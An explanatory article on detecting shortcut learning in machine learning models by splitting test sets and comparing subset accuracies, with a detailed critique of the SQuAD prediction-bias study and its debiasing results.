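# Detecting spurious shortcut features in machine learning models by comparing accuracy on subsets of test data

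## What a shortcut is and how splitting a test set can reveal it

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a feature that is correlated with the right answer in familiar data but isn't what the task is about. The rule fails on data where the two are no longer correlated. For example, a model might recognise cows by the grass they stand on, or a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it. One way to detect a shortcut is to split the test data by the suspected feature and compare the model's accuracy on each subset.

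A developer fits a model to a training set, which consists of examples that each come with the correct answer, or label. The developer then runs the model on a test set, which consists of examples of the same task that were not used in training, and reports its accuracy, the percentage of labels it gets right. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024) say in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* that the test set needs the most careful design of all the data in a project, because the model's score on it is supposed to predict how the model will do once people use it.

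A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in some data but is irrelevant to the task. Statisticians use "spurious" differently, for any correlation that is not causal. For example, the range of the tides and the brightness of the night rise and fall together because both follow the phases of the moon. A statistician would call this correlation spurious, though a model could use the brightness of the night to predict tidal range fairly well. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how machine learning researchers use the term and found very few papers that relied on the causal definition. Researchers mostly ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a human would use it, or whether it does harm.

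Relevance is the sense that matters for splitting a test set, and it depends on how people define the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates this with photographs of birds. The background is spurious if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their looks, but it is relevant if the task is to sort the same birds by habitat, in which case the bird's own features are spurious.

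### Why an ordinary test set misses a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder or different test conditions. The idea already had several names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, and the paper brought the cases together under a common definition. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the faces of the people who asked them.

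"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small neural network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures that broke the layout, because it had learned to go by position instead of shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also fit any test set with the same layout, so no score on such a test set, however high, can show which rule the network learned.

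Standard practice produces this kind of test set. Developers usually divide one pool of data at random into training and test sets, so any quirk of the pool ends up in both. Ferrer and colleagues give the example of medical speech data in which patients were recorded in one room and healthy volunteers in another. A model that relies on differences between the rooms will do well on the test set but badly on recordings from another clinic.

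Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that the training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. So 98% of the training images with a land background show landbirds, and 85% of those with a water background show waterbirds. A rule that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, or 95%. It would do about as well on any test set with the same mix.

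A real network uses the bird to some extent, but its average accuracy hides how much it also uses the background. With ordinary training, the network that Sagawa and colleagues tested reached 97.3% accuracy averaged over the training mix of birds and backgrounds, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations.

Shortcuts remain a problem in larger models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight large language models on 368 new sentence pairs, too recent for any of the models to have seen. The models had to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Some pairs imitated the style of MNLI, a well-known benchmark with familiar giveaways such as negation words in the contradictions, and the others avoided those giveaways. When all the nouns were deleted, all eight models kept more of their performance on the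 benchmark-style pairs than on the others. When the small function words that carry the giveaways were deleted, the advantage reversed. The first result alone could simply mean that the benchmark-style pairs were easier, but the reversal is much harder to explain that way.

### A correlation in the data and its use by the model

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which occurs only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. A spurious feature found in a dataset is therefore only a candidate shortcut until there is evidence that a model uses it.

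In *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics*, Murali, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a network to label images made of two small pictures, one stacked on top of the other. The task was to identify the bottom picture as a coat or a dress. The top picture was the spurious feature, and it always matched the label. In one version it was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to learn. In another it was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to learn than the clothes. They then blanked out the top picture to test how accurately the network labelled the clothes alone.

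| Top picture (always matches the label) | Ordinary test accuracy | Accuracy with the top picture blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Aeroplane or car | 99.12% | 98.95% |

The correlation was perfect in both versions. The network trained with the digits had learned next to nothing about clothes, and its accuracy fell to chance, while the network trained with the vehicles had not used them. Both networks scored above 99% on the ordinary test, so those scores did not reveal the difference. Murali and colleagues conclude that a network relies on a spurious feature when it is easier to learn than the intended one.

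Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on the model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that in MNLI, the odds that a sentence pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. That figure describes the dataset and doesn't depend on any model. Ravuru and Srivastava also examined two language models trained on MNLI, and found that BERT used features associated with contradiction that RoBERTa did not. Checking the dataset can therefore identify possible shortcuts, but only a model's behaviour can show that it uses them, and the result applies to that model.

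### The procedure in four steps

Comparing subsets is one of the cheaper ways to get such evidence. It needs the test items, their labels and the model's answers, with no retraining and no look inside the model. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, spell out a version for question answering, and the general form goes like this:

1. Name a candidate shortcut. It has to be specific enough to check, for instance "the model picks whichever possible answer stands closest to the words of the question". "The model doesn't really understand the text" is no use here.
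2. Write a splitting rule, a procedure that assigns each test item to a subset. It can be a true-or-false test, such as whether a sentence contains the word "never". It can also be a measurement with a threshold: count the words between the answer and the nearest question word, then put items at or below some number in one subset and the rest in the other.
3. Score the same model on each subset, with the same measure.
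4. Read the accuracy gap, the score on one subset minus the score on the other.

Ferrer and colleagues already recommend reporting results on subsets, such as younger and older speakers, as general good practice. The procedure adds a guess about how the model gets its answers, and subsets chosen because their results should differ if the guess is right.

The fourth step is the most difficult. One subset may be harder for people and models alike, whether or not the model uses the shortcut. A gap can also arise by chance, especially since the most informative items are often the rarest. The Waterbirds validation set (a separate held-out set used for making design choices) has only 133 images of waterbirds on land. An accuracy of 60% on 133 images has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points in either direction, so a 5-point gap would be weak evidence of a shortcut. The size of the gap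 also depends on which kind of split the researcher has made.

### Presence splits and agreement splits

Test data can be split by whether the shortcut feature is present (a presence split) or by whether the shortcut would give the right answer (an agreement split). The two are easy to confuse, and they can give opposite impressions of the same model.

Take a made-up task with the labels "yes" and "no", and a cue that goes with "yes" in the training data. The candidate shortcut is to answer "yes" when the cue is present and "no" when it is absent. Crossing the cue with the label gives a four-cell table, here filled in with the model's accuracy:

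| | Label "yes" | Label "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 95% | 65% |
| Cue absent | 75% | 85% |

The presence split compares the two rows. The agreement split compares the diagonal where the shortcut is right (the 95% and 85% cells) with the diagonal where it is wrong (the 65% and 75% cells). Suppose first that every cell holds the same number of items.

- Presence split: (95 + 65) / 2 = 80% with the cue, and (75 + 85) / 2 = 80% without it. The gap is 0.
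- Agreement split: (95 + 85) / 2 = 90% where the shortcut is right, and (65 + 75) / 2 = 70% where it is wrong. The gap is 20 points.

A researcher who ran only the presence split would wrongly conclude that this model doesn't use the cue. The cue raises accuracy from 75% to 95% when the true answer is "yes", and lowers it from 85% to 65% when the true answer is "no". In both cases, the model answers "yes" 20 percentage points more often when the cue is present. The presence split combines the two cases, so the gain and the equally large loss in accuracy cancel out.

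Test data rarely have equal numbers of items in each cell, though. Suppose now that 90% of the items with the cue are "yes" and 90% of the items without it are "no", roughly the kind of skew found in Waterbirds. The model and its accuracy in each cell stay the same.

- With the cue: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 65 = 85.5 + 6.5 = 92%.
- Without the cue: 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 75 = 76.5 + 7.5 = 84%.

The presence gap has grown from 0 to 8 points only because the mix of labels changed. If half of all the items carry the cue, the agreement gap is still 20 points, since each side of that split still contains equal numbers of items from its two cells. Overall accuracy has risen from 80% to 88% because the skewed test set makes a model that uses the cue look more accurate.

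A model that ignores the cue can also show a presence gap. Suppose such a model is 95% accurate on "yes" items and 75% accurate on "no" items. On the skewed data, it scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 75 = 93% on items with the cue and 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 95 = 77% on items without it. This 16-point gap is twice that of the model that uses the cue. The agreement gap of the model that ignores the cue is 0 as long as half the items carry the cue.

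That last condition matters because the agreement split can also mislead. If the cue appears in only one item in ten and the rest of the skew stays the same, the items the shortcut gets right are mostly "no" items without the cue, and the same model, which doesn't use the cue, scores 77% on them. It scores 93% on the items the shortcut gets wrong, which are mostly "yes" items without the cue. Its accuracy is therefore 16 points higher where the shortcut is wrong, the opposite of the gap that using the shortcut would produce.

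Recent papers often call the two sides of an agreement split "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting". Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, define an item as bias-aligned when its spurious feature fits the dominant pattern in the training data and bias-conflicting when it goes against that pattern. If most dogs in the training data are white and most cats are black, a black dog is bias-conflicting. Unlike a presence split, an agreement split therefore needs a claim about which answer the feature points to, and that claim comes from the training data.

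Giving each cell the same weight avoids the mixing problem. If that isn't done, the data should at least be balanced so that the feature carries no information about the label. The Waterbirds test images are balanced like this, with 2,225 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background, so the background-only rule that got 95% on the training images would get exactly 50%. Reporting every cell separately is safer still, because a reader can then work out either gap for any mix of items. Sagawa and colleagues form one group for each combination of feature and label, which makes four groups for Waterbirds and six for MNLI (three labels, with or without a negation word). They then report accuracy on the worst group beside the average.

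## Question answering on SQuAD: seven suspected shortcuts and how the data were split

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia articles. Each question refers to one passage, and the answer is a span, an unbroken run of words in that passage. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) gives an example about the inventor Nikola Tesla, whose uncles raised money in January 1880 "to help him leave Gospić for Prague where he was to study". The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" and the answer is "Prague".

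A model can get this right without understanding the passage. The question asks for a city and the passage names only two possible answers, so even a crude rule has a fair chance. Mikula and colleagues listed seven features that such rules might use and ran the four-step procedure on each. They scored models on SQuAD's validation set of 10,570 questions (the test set isn't public) and counted only exact matches as correct.

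### Seven features and the reasons to suspect them

For each feature, Mikula and colleagues wrote a small program, which they call a heuristic, that computes a number for every test item. They then split the items by whether that number was above or below a threshold.

| Feature | Number the heuristic computes |
|---|---|
| Word distance | Words between the answer and the nearest word from the question |
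| Shared words | Different words that occur in both the question and the passage |
| Answer position | Place of the sentence containing the answer (first, second and so on) |
| TF-IDF similarity | Overlap in wording between question and answer, from 0 to 1, with rare words counting for more |
| Answer length | Words in the answer |
| Matching entities | Names in the passage of the kind the question asks for, such as people for "Who" |
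| Subject position | Whether the answer comes before the question's subject, after it, or after several mentions of it |

The project began with a master's thesis at Masaryk University, *Think Twice Before You Answer* (Mikula, 2022). Mikula's task was to survey the biases that other researchers had reported and add new ones if he could. The team added two of the seven features, matching entities and subject position. The other five come from earlier papers, whose evidence varies a lot in kind and strength.

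The suspicion about word distance goes back to Jia and Liang, who added a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. In one passage, the quarterback John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model changed its answer from Elway to Dean. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. People's scores fell from 92.6% to 79.5%, and Jia and Liang attributed much of that drop to ordinary mistakes.

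Mikula and colleagues take this to mean that models favour spans close to the question's words. The models may instead have picked the sentence most like the question, regardless of where the answer was in it. Counting the words between the answer and the question's words wouldn't capture this very well.

For shared words, Mikula and colleagues cite Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, who studied overlap between question and passage in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?* (2021). When Shinoda and colleagues added machine-written questions to the training data, BERT-Base, a small version of the BERT language model, often got worse on questions with low overlap and better on questions with high overlap. The heuristic counts the same kind of overlap. But Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, who reuse the code from "Think Twice" in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance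 on Shortcuts?* (2025), describe the shortcut as assuming that the answer itself contains words from the question. Counting the words a question shares with the whole passage doesn't distinguish these two shortcuts.

Answer position was a weak candidate from the start. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained BERT only on the 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answers are in the first sentence of the passage. Its F1 was 85.8% on validation questions with answers in the first sentence and 12.1% on the rest, so a model can learn this shortcut. But when they trained BERT on all 87,599 training questions, its F1 was 88.7% and 88.6% on the same two groups. Only about a third of the answers in the full training set are in the first sentence, so a model that always looked there would usually be wrong.

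*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) helps to explain the contrast. It compares how easily models learn from data in which only one of three shortcuts works: using the answer's position, matching words with the question, or matching the type of answer. On SQuAD, the data with the position shortcut were the easiest to learn for every model tested except RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Models seem to learn to use position quickly when it helps on the training data, and it doesn't help much on ordinary SQuAD.

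The evidence for suspecting TF-IDF similarity and answer length is indirect. TF-IDF turns a text into a list of word weights, with higher weights for words that are rare in the collection, and the heuristic compares the lists for the question and the answer. In 2019, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer used TF-IDF as a deliberately biased model to train a second model not to copy it. Mikula and colleagues infer from this that matching keywords is a shortcut worth testing. For answer length, they cite a 2020 paper by Bartolo and colleagues, who found that models trained on SQuAD make more mistakes when the answer is long. That finding is itself an accuracy gap, so measuring it again on a new model can confirm that the gap exists but can't show whether the model is biased towards short answers or long answers are harder to mark off.

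Mikula and colleagues also tested features of their own. They suspected that models only look for a name of the right kind, in which case a passage with several such names should confuse them. Weissenborn and colleagues had made a similar point in a 2017 paper, mentioned by Jia and Liang, which argued that matching types and keywords is enough to answer many SQuAD questions. Mikula's team added subject position because a model's answers seemed to depend on where the subject of the question appears in the passage.

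### What kind of split this is

The made-up task in the previous section had two labels, so a cue pointed to "yes" or "no" and a four-cell table covered every case. In SQuAD the answer can be any span in the passage, so there is no fixed set of labels to cross with a feature, and presence splits are harder to distinguish from agreement splits.

Five of the heuristics use the correct answer: word distance, answer position, TF-IDF similarity, answer length and subject position. Their splits resemble agreement splits, because the correct answer fits the suspected shortcut in one subset (for example, it is short or close to the question's words) but not in the other. The other two, shared words and matching entities, use only the question and the passage. They measure how much of a feature is present, regardless of which answer it favours, so their splits are closer to presence splits.

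Štefánik and colleagues describe the procedure as dividing items by whether the shortcut can solve them, which is too strong for most of the heuristics. A short distance, for example, means only that the shortcut might help. In the Tesla passage, "Prague" is three words away from "to", which also occurs in the question, but "study" is right next to the same "to", so a rule that picked the nearest word would answer "study". A true agreement split would need a program that uses the shortcut to produce an answer, which the researcher could then check.

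Each heuristic also splits the data by one feature at a time, so the subsets can differ in other ways. For example, items with a long word distance may also have longer answers, and then answer length may explain part of the accuracy gap attributed to distance. *Which Shortcut Solution* avoids this problem for its three shortcuts by selecting items where one works and the other two fail, but each additional condition leaves fewer items.

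### From two accuracies to a prediction bias

Once there is a threshold, the simplest thing to report would be the difference between the two accuracies. Mikula and colleagues report a smaller number, which they call prediction bias. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Compute the heuristic's number for every item, and split the items at the threshold.
2. Draw 800 items at random from one subset, allowing repeats, and record the model's accuracy on them. Do this 100 times. This is the bootstrap, and the spread of the 100 accuracies shows how much the score varies by chance.
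3. Take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the 100 accuracies, which cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. They are the lower and upper ends of a confidence interval.
4. Do the same for the other subset.
5. Report the distance between the two intervals, or zero if they overlap.

With L for the lower end of an interval, U for the upper end, and the numbers 1 and 2 for the subsets, the formula is:

prediction bias = max(0, L₁ − U₂, L₂ − U₁)

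Suppose a model's true accuracy is 85% on one subset and 75% on the other, with 800 items in each. The standard error of the higher score is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 800), or 1.26 percentage points, so the interval is ±1.96 standard errors, or about ±2.5 points. The standard error of the lower score is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 800), or 1.53 points, so its interval is ±3.0 points.

- Lower end of the better subset: 85 − 2.5 = 82.5%.
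- Upper end of the worse subset: 75 + 3.0 = 78.0%.
- Prediction bias: 82.5 − 78.0 = 4.5 points.

For a model with an accuracy of around 80%, the calculation deducts about 5.5 points from the 10-point accuracy gap. A model can therefore have a prediction bias of zero and still have a true gap of 5 points, which many people would want to know about.

How much disappears depends on the sample size, which the researcher chooses. With the same model and data, the intervals in the example would overlap at a sample size of 200, giving a prediction bias of 0, while a sample size of 3,200 would give about 7.3 points. The example's figure is therefore only meaningful alongside its sample size, 800, and isn't comparable with a prediction bias from a study that used a different one.

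In a standard bootstrap, each sample is as large as the set it comes from, so there is no sample size to choose. At the threshold that Mikula and colleagues chose for word distance, the subsets contain 1,651 and 8,919 items. If the accuracy were 75% on the smaller subset and 85% on the larger one, the intervals from a standard bootstrap would be about 7.2 points apart. Drawing only 800 items ignores some of the evidence, but it gives every feature roughly the same deduction, so a feature with a rare subset doesn't look weaker just because its interval is wider.

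The deduction still varies with the model's accuracy, because scores near 100% vary less from sample to sample. A model that scores 95% and 85% has the same 10-point gap as one that scores 85% and 75%, but its prediction bias is 6.0 points, compared with 4.5 for the other model. When two models differ a lot in overall accuracy, part of the difference in their prediction bias comes from the deduction.

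The bootstrap also adds some noise. With 100 samples, the 2.5% quantile depends on the three or four lowest scores, so repeating the calculation with new random draws would typically move the prediction bias in the example by about half a point. Mikula and colleagues warn against calling a model more biased towards one feature than another when the two figures are close.

They also report accuracy on the worse subset alongside the prediction bias, because a model can reduce its bias by getting worse at the easy items. If the model in the example dropped from 85% to 80% on its better subset and stayed at 75% on the other, the gap would shrink from 10 points to 5 even though the model had not improved on either subset.

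### How the search chose the thresholds

Most of the heuristics produce a range of numbers with no obvious cutoff. For word distance, for example, "far" could start at four words or at ten. Mikula and colleagues searched for each threshold, trying values in steps of 1 for numbers above 1 and in steps of 0.1 between 0 and 1. Both subsets had to contain at least 1,600 items, twice the sample size, unless a feature had only one significant threshold, in which case a subset larger than 800 was enough. Among the thresholds that met these requirements, they kept the one with the largest prediction bias for BERT-Base.

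| Feature | Threshold | Items in the worse subset | Share of the 10,570 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word distance | 7 | 1,651 | 16% |
| Shared words | 3 | 3,281 | 31% |
| Answer length | 4 | 3,124 | 30% |
| TF-IDF similarity | 0.1 | 954 | 9% |
| Matching entities | 0 | 5,006 | 47% |
| Subject position | 1 | 1,672 | 16% |

TF-IDF similarity qualified under the exception, with 954 items. The paper's appendix lists no threshold for answer position. The likely reason is that every threshold gave the same result, since Mikula and colleagues report a prediction bias of zero on this feature for BERT-Base, the model they used in the search.

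Small decisions about how to count words can move an item across these thresholds. In the Tesla example, the word distance is 3 if "to" counts as a question word. If only words with some content count, the nearest one is Tesla's name, eleven words before "Prague", and the item moves from the near subset to the far one. It also crosses the threshold for shared words, because the question and the passage share five words but only two of them ("Tesla" and "1880") have much content. The paper's definitions don't cover how to treat common words such as "to", so repeating the splits requires the team's code.

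The threshold for matching entities doesn't fit the hypothesis behind it. Mikula and colleagues expected several names of the right kind to confuse a model, but a threshold of 0 separates passages with no matching name from passages with at least one. Passages with one matching name and passages with six are in the same subset, so this split can't show whether extra names confuse the model. The search chose 0 because the gap between the subsets was largest there, without taking the hypothesis into account.

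The search also ignores which subset the model does better on. The formula gives a positive number either way, so a model that does worse where the shortcut should help would still get a positive prediction bias. This may have happened with TF-IDF similarity. The appendix gives the size of the worse subset but not which side of the threshold it is on. An answer that shares no words with the question, such as "Prague", has a similarity of 0, and most short factual answers are probably like that. If so, the 954 items in the worse subset are the ones with high similarity, and BERT-Base did worse on questions whose answers repeat their keywords. A model that relied on matching keywords should do better on those questions. Reporting the sign of the gap would settle the matter without extra work.

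### The 95.06% figure and the lower bound

Mikula and colleagues write that the model's true gap is 95.06% likely to be at least as large as its prediction bias, which is the distance between the two subsets' confidence intervals. The true accuracy on the better subset has a 97.5% chance of being above the lower end of its interval, and the true accuracy on the worse subset has the same chance of being below the upper end of its own. If both hold, the true gap is at least as large as the distance between the intervals, and the 95.06% comes from multiplying the two chances (0.975 × 0.975).

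For a threshold fixed in advance, this is too cautious. The true gap can exceed the prediction bias even when one of the two conditions fails, because if one fails by a small amount, the other usually holds by enough to compensate. With accuracies of 85% and 75% and 800 items in each subset, the chance that the prediction bias doesn't exceed the true gap is about 99.7%. The real subsets are larger, so the chance is higher.

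But Mikula and colleagues searched for the threshold with the largest gap on the same validation items they used to report that gap, and the largest of several noisy gaps tends to be too large by chance. Multiplying 0.975 by itself doesn't account for this, so the 95.06% doesn't strictly apply to the published numbers for BERT-Base. Choosing the threshold on half of the items and measuring the gap on the other half would avoid this bias.

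The practical damage is probably small. At these levels of accuracy, even a prediction bias just above zero requires an observed gap of about 5.5 points. With 1,651 items in one subset and 8,919 in the other, the standard error of the gap is about 1.1 points, so chance would have to produce a deviation of five standard errors. Trying a few dozen thresholds won't produce one that large, especially since most of them split the items almost exactly as neighbouring thresholds do. We can therefore be more confident that a gap exists than the 95.06% suggests, though its exact size is less certain than the two decimal places imply.

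The search also biases comparisons between models against BERT-Base. Mikula and colleagues used the thresholds that were worst for BERT-Base to evaluate the other models too, but another model might have its largest gap at a different threshold. The size of this bias is hard to know without repeating the search for each model.

Mikula and colleagues also call prediction bias a lower bound, because the search may have missed the threshold with the largest gap. This is quite plausible for word distance. The worse subset has 1,651 items, only 51 more than the minimum. If these are the items with distant question words, a threshold of 8 would probably have left too few. The gap might have kept growing at 8, 10 or 15 words.

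However, the figure bounds only the accuracy gap, not the model's reliance on the shortcut, which can be smaller than the prediction bias if one subset is naturally harder. If natural difficulty explains 8 of the 10 points between the earlier model's 85% and 75%, the shortcut accounts for 2 points, less than half of the 4.5 that the formula gives.

Mikula and colleagues estimated natural difficulty from the answers of three annotators in SQuAD's validation set. They scored the annotators against one another on the same subsets, calculated a prediction bias for each comparison and kept the smallest, which leaves more of a model's gap to be attributed to the shortcut. The formula, which is the same one used for the models, lowers the human figure by about 5 points, so a human prediction bias of zero doesn't mean that people found the two subsets equally hard.

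## Question answering on SQuAD: what the gaps showed about models, datasets and debiasing

In 2023, Mikula and colleagues released results for seven language models, all small by current standards. They fine-tuned five on SQuAD, meaning they took models already trained on general text and trained them further on SQuAD's questions. The other two, T0 and Flan-T5, had been trained to follow instructions for many tasks, and the team tested them without further training.

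Štefánik and colleagues used the measure again in 2025 on ten models. Five came from the thirty most-downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so people were still using systems of this kind. But all ten were specialised SQuAD models, and we can't tell from either study how much current chatbots rely on these shortcuts.

### Gaps for models and for people

The table shows the prediction bias in percentage points for the four features with the largest gaps, and the average over all seven features. The last column shows accuracy on the lower-scoring of the two word-distance subsets, presumably the one where answers are far from the question's words.

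| | Answer length | Word distance | TF-IDF similarity | Matching entities | Average of seven | Accuracy on worse word-distance subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 12.5 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 70.7% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 11.6 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 77.8% |
| ELECTRA-Base | 10.3 | 8.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 76.2% |
| T5-Large | 12.5 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 80.9% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 10.9 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 82.4% |
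| T0 | 16.7 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 78.1% |
| Flan-T5-Large | 13.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 83.0% |
| People | 13.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 81.1% |

The bottom row is the human reference, which estimates natural difficulty from the answers of SQuAD's annotators. It assumes that people don't use the shortcut. The human accuracies are low because an annotator whose answer is one word longer than another annotator's counts as wrong, so they don't show that RoBERTa-Large reads better than people do.

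People have a large gap only on answer length. Mikula and colleagues think this is because it is harder to decide where a long answer starts and ends. Answer length is also the largest gap for each of the five fine-tuned models, but their gaps are smaller than the human one, so they are not evidence of a shortcut. This feature makes up 44% of BERT-Base's average gap. The average over the other six features is 2.6 for BERT-Base, 1.4 for RoBERTa-Large, 0.4 for Flan-T5 and 0.3 for people.

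The evidence is much better for word distance, where prediction bias is 8.6 for BERT-Base and 0.3 for people. Before the formula's deduction for chance, the gaps are roughly 14 points for BERT-Base and 5 for people, so human disagreement leaves about 9 points of BERT-Base's gap unexplained.

T0 shows why the gap has to be reported with the accuracy on the worse subset. It looks less dependent on the word-distance shortcut than RoBERTa-Large, with a prediction bias of 3.2 compared with 4.8, but it gets only 78.1% on the worse subset, while RoBERTa-Large gets 82.4%. T0's gap is smaller because it trails RoBERTa-Large by even more on the easier questions. RoBERTa-Large is still the better choice for someone who needs correct answers to the harder questions.

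### Pre-training, size and instructions

RoBERTa-Base was pre-trained on much more text than BERT-Base and has a lower average prediction bias (3.5 versus 4.0), although its bias on matching entities is higher. ELECTRA-Base, which was pre-trained on a different task, has almost the same average bias as RoBERTa-Base. Its bias is lower on four features, mostly by small amounts.

Mikula and colleagues credit model size with the largest reduction in bias, 1.2 points for RoBERTa-Large. That figure is relative to BERT-Base, so it includes the effect of RoBERTa's extra pre-training text. A comparison with RoBERTa-Base is fairer and gives a difference of 0.7 points. T5-Large, which generates its answer instead of marking a span, has about the same bias as RoBERTa-Large.

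The team trained each model only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The broad pattern held when Štefánik and colleagues trained new versions of all five fine-tuned models. They reported the gap as a percentage of accuracy, averaged over five features. BERT-Base again had the largest gap at 7.15%, followed by ELECTRA-Base (5.19%), RoBERTa-Base (5.09%), T5-Large (4.65%) and RoBERTa-Large (3.93%).

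Flan-T5 comes close to the human reference on every feature except word distance, while T0 has the highest average in the table. Mikula and colleagues conclude that training on many tasks doesn't necessarily reduce bias. However, Flan-T5 was trained on SQuAD, as one of more than 1,800 tasks, and T0 wasn't. T0 may do badly on long answers partly because it wasn't trained on examples of where SQuAD's annotators tend to end them. The two models were also trained on different numbers of tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

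### Models trained on other datasets

Mikula and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-Large on three other datasets and measured the gaps on the same SQuAD subsets. AdversarialQA contains questions people wrote to make a model answer incorrectly, NaturalQuestions contains real search queries, and TriviaQA contains trivia questions whose answers are mostly short names.

| Training data | Answer length | Word distance | TF-IDF similarity | Matching entities | Shared words | Accuracy on worse word-distance subset |
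|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 10.9 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 82.4% |
| AdversarialQA | 12.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 80.1% |
| NaturalQuestions | 8.2 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 71.6% |
| TriviaQA | 43.2 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 52.2% |
| People | 13.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 81.1% |

Training on TriviaQA magnified every bias that the SQuAD model had, although the increase for word distance is too small to matter much. The gap on answer length is huge, with an accuracy of 21.3% on long answers. A model that has rarely seen a long answer will tend to give short ones. The gap is also three times the human one, so the natural difficulty of long answers can't explain it.

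Only the AdversarialQA model reduced all three biases that were larger in the SQuAD model than in people: word distance, TF-IDF similarity and matching entities. Mikula and colleagues take this as support for collecting questions adversarially. But for all seven features, the AdversarialQA model is less accurate than the SQuAD model on the worse subset. The gaps shrank because it lost even more accuracy on the easier questions, which is a weaker result than improving on the harder ones.

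### Three ways to remove a bias

Debiasing methods change the training so that a model gains less from using a shortcut. Mikula and colleagues applied three of these methods to BERT-Base, separately for each of the six features on which it had a measurable bias.

Their own simple baseline, resampling, splits the training data at the threshold used for the test data and repeats items from the smaller subset until both subsets are the same size.

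Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer built their deliberately biased TF-IDF model for a method called LearnedMixin. Mikula and colleagues instead trained a biased model for each feature, using only the subset where BERT-Base did better. During training, LearnedMixin multiplies the main model's probabilities by the biased model's, with an adjustable weight for the biased model. If the main model gives two answers equal probability and the biased model gives the right one 90%, the combined probability is also 90%, so the main model has little left to learn from this item. If the biased model gives the right answer only 10%, the error is large and the main model has to correct it. The main model runs alone at test time.

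Confidence regularization, from a 2020 paper by Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, also needs a biased model, but it starts from an ordinary trained model, the teacher. A new model learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, after the method has made them less confident on items the biased model finds easy. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, give the formula for a task with two possible answers. With z for the teacher's probability of an answer and b for the biased model's probability of the correct one:

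target = z^(1−b) / (z^(1−b) + (1−z)^(1−b))

If the teacher is 95% sure, the new model's target is 64% when b is 0.8 and stays at 95% when b is 0.

The next table compares the effect on prediction bias with the change in F1 on the three other datasets, which are out-of-distribution. Each row averages six models, one for each treated feature. The first two columns refer to the feature that the model was meant to stop using.

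| Method | Prediction bias | Accuracy on worse subset | AdversarialQA | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 75.1% | | | | |
| Resampling | 2.9 | 74.4% | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.75 | −0.45 |
| LearnedMixin | 2.3 | 71.6% | −0.22 | −13.85 | −1.88 | −5.31 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 76.1% | −0.17 | +5.88 | +1.28 | +2.33 |

LearnedMixin reduced prediction bias more than any other debiasing method but did the worst on other datasets. Confidence regularization did the best on those datasets, though it hardly changed the bias. Resampling was the only method that lowered the bias on all six features.

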